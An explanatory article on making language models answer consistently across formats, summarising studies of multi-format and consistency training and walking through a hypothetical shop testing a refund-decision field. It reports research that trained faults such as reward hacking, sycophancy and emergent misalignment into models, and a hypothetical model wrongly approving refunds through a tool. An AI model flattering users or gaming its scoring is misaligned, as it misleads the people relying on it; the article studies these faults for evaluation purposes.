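A developer with access to the weights can train the model on varied formats. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings per format. They then trained GLM4-9B, an open-weight model, and tested it on questions it had not seen. They counted a format as solved if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

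| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The second and third rows used the same number of training examples, so the difference in their results came from the variety of formats. More multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice scores but not consistency.

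The gap between the two columns exaggerates how fragile the model is. Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right, which inflates the first column. A fairer comparison uses the hardest format, fill-in-the-blank. Before training, GLM4-9B solved 24.8 percent of questions in that format, so it could not have solved more than that in all four. Of the questions it solved as fill-in-the-blank, it solved about half in every format before training and about 60 percent after. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0 percent of all questions in every format without extra training, more than the smaller model did after training.

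Other results are less encouraging. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on varied prompt formats, and the spread in performance across formats shrank reliably in only one. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Training on several templates generally helped, but with every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40 to 57 percent of performance.

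They also found a likely reason why mixing formats can work badly. When a model learned from several templates of the same example at once, the templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of its parameters in conflicting directions. Using one template per training step avoided the conflict and, on Llama 3.2 1B, raised the score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. All these experiments measure whether models answer ordinary questions correctly, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

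### Consistency training and misalignment

*Consistency training* targets the problem more directly by teaching a model to answer variants of a prompt the same way. One version penalizes the model when two variants produce different probabilities. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that this penalty reduced disagreement in the Llama models on held-out examples from the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues found that a similar penalty gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than simply training on varied formats.

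Even if consistency training worked perfectly, it would not specify which answer the model should give consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained faults into open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

In one of the seven methods, the model answers each prompt once plainly, once with step-by-step reasoning and once in JSON. The researchers then train the model only on examples where the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others. The table combines all seven methods.

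| Fault | Training runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% of 175 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 |

The training that usually weakened two of the faults usually strengthened sycophancy. Africa and Mani think the effect depends on how stable a fault is. Reward hacking took many forms, so the model's answers often disagreed. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to a mathematics problem, and they did so in much the same way each time, so filtering out disagreement removes little.

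A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Training models on their own answers, without selecting or revising them, barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 percentage points), while a method in which the model first revised its answers raised it by 7.8 points. The steps that produce or select the preferred answer therefore seem to affect sycophancy. Reward hacking fell even without these steps, so training a model on its own output probably explains much of that drop.

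These results do not mean that consistency training would make a typical commercial assistant more sycophantic. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the versions without instruction training and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained versions. Africa and Mani also note that earlier work found benefits in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were already mostly not sycophantic. If a model usually behaves well, making it consistent will tend to preserve that behavior.

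So an answer can be stable across formats and still be unsafe. The shop's model would pass any test of consistency across formats if it approved every refund that a customer demanded firmly enough, whether it answered in prose, in JSON or through a tool.

Agreement between two formats may also be less reliable than it seems. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt changes only from "Answer" to "ANSWER". The model gives the same correct answer both times, but many of the measured interactions behind it change in size or direction. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that a third format would produce the same answer.

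### A check for one refund field

Suppose an enforced schema places the shop's `reason` field before its `decision` field, which accepts only "approve", "deny" and "escalate". The shop wants its software to pay approved refunds without employee review. Before running any tests, the shop decides to tolerate wrongful approvals on at most 1 percent of the requests it should not approve.

The shop collects 300 past requests that its employees agree should not be approved. Many should be close calls or lack the evidence needed to decide, because format matters most in those cases. The shop also adds 100 valid requests, since a model that approves nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

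It then crosses four ways of answering with three orders of the options:

- free text
- JSON that the prompt requests
- JSON that the decoder enforces
- tools for approving, denying and escalating, with a test version of `issue_refund` that pays nothing

The shop keeps the policy, the customer's email and the model's thinking settings the same. It sends every request twice in each of the 12 formats, which takes 9,600 calls to the model. The shop offers the tools without forcing the model to call one, because some current models reject forced calls.

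For each format, it counts the wrongful approvals, the valid refunds that the model did not approve, and the replies without a readable decision. It also compares each verdict with the one for the same case in the deployed format, using the differences between identical runs as the baseline. Adapting two counts from Liu and colleagues, it records how many requests the model wrongly approves in at least one format and how many in all of them. If those counts are 20 and 4, the format decides the outcome for 16 requests, apart from ordinary variation between runs, and no choice among these formats would fix the other 4.

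Imaginary results for the first run might look like this, taking the worst of the three orders for each count:

| Way of answering | Wrongful approvals (of 300) | No readable decision (of 400) | Valid refunds not approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced JSON | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Requested JSON | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Free text | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Tools | 11 | 3 | 4 |

If a test of 300 cases produces no wrongful approvals, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, provided that future requests resemble the test cases. A single wrongful approval in the deployed format would raise that upper limit to about 1.6 percent, which rules out relying on the field at a 1 percent tolerance unless a larger test brings the limit back down.

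With these results, the shop could use the enforced field for now. It could not give the same model the real `issue_refund` tool, with which the model wrongly approved 3.7 percent of the requests, or cite the zero as evidence that the model handles refunds safely in general. If the shop's software can also pay refunds through another format, such as requested JSON when enforcement is unavailable, that format must meet the same limit, and none of the other formats does here.

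The shop should also test the features it believes are protecting it by removing them one at a time. If wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20 when `decision` came before `reason`, the field order would be a safety control, and a programmer who rearranged the schema for convenience could disable it without noticing.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on one model version where the provider allows it and repeating the tests after every update, however minor. Hosted models can also change without a new name, so the shop could run 40 of the closest cases every day and repeat the full test if more verdicts change than normally do between identical runs. An employee would have to approve the refunds until that test is finished.
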